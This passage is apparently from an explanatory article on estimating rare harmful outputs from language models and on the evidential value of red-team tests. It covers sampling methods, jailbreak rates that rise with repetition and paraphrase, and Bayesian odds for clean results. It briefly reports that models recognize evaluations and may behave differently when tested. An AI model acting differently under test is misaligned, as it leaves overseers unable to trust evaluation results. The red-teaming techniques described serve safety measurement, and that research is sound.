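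One proposal is to retrain the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. Without a rule against raising risk, however, training improved the forecast partly by making the model more likely to leak, and the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

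Estimating elicitation probabilities also takes many samples, because a one-in-10,000 answer appears about once in 10,000 tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version gives a particular harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

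In their tests, one Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when given each request once, and to 74% of them at least once when given each one 10,000 times. Rewording mattered as much as repetition. For one request, an ordinary paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

After measuring 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases, Angell and colleagues could accurately predict the worst case among unseen prompts. The set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests. They split it at random, so nearly every request in the unseen part also had versions in the measured part. The test therefore covered new wordings of familiar requests and provides little evidence about new requests.

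Outsiders can also estimate how often rare events occur without access to a model's weights. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and replies. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates more prompts near them, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts that remain after four rounds represent about one in 10,000 of the original distribution.

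Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. The prompts were assembled from another model's vocabulary, and no real population of users would write them, so the paper presents the probabilities as a way to compare models, not as estimates of failures in use.

### What a clean test is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without failures should change anyone's opinion of a model. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial produces a harmful output if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. After *n* independent trials with no harmful output, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

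[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that one result can shift these odds within a given testing budget.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model once in 2,000. Passing all 520 prompts then multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still put the chance that it is unsafe at 44%. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the factor is 0.07 and the chance falls to 7%. Passing the test is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. By the usual calculation for failure-free tests, it gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%.

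Even that may be too optimistic, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones.

Expert attackers can provide much more evidence per trial. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that if unsafe models fail on one in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on one in 2,000. But a high attack success rate alone does not make a test informative. If the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of model, the factor is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and neither a failed nor a successful campaign helps distinguish them.

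The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. A second trial requires a different tester to start from scratch.

To measure *q*₁, testers need a positive control, meaning a model they know to be unsafe. Grok 4.5 was close to one in FAR.AI's comparison, so the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong evidence that neither is as weak as Grok against the same techniques.

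Measuring *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model whose safeguards are known to be acceptable. When a search breaks every system tested, as AISI's had by late 2025, its success does not show which systems are better, although the time it takes still might.

Both rates depend on the testing procedure as well as the model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates a well-defined quantity only once testers specify the attackers' goals and conditions and what counts as success. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which would make a clean result less informative than the formula implies. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

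Kaur asks developers to publish the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the correlation between trials and both rates. Her preliminary review of nine public documents found only one result with exact counts of failures and trials, and none with information about correlation. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for example, gave four failures among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but counted prompts rather than replies, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful reply.
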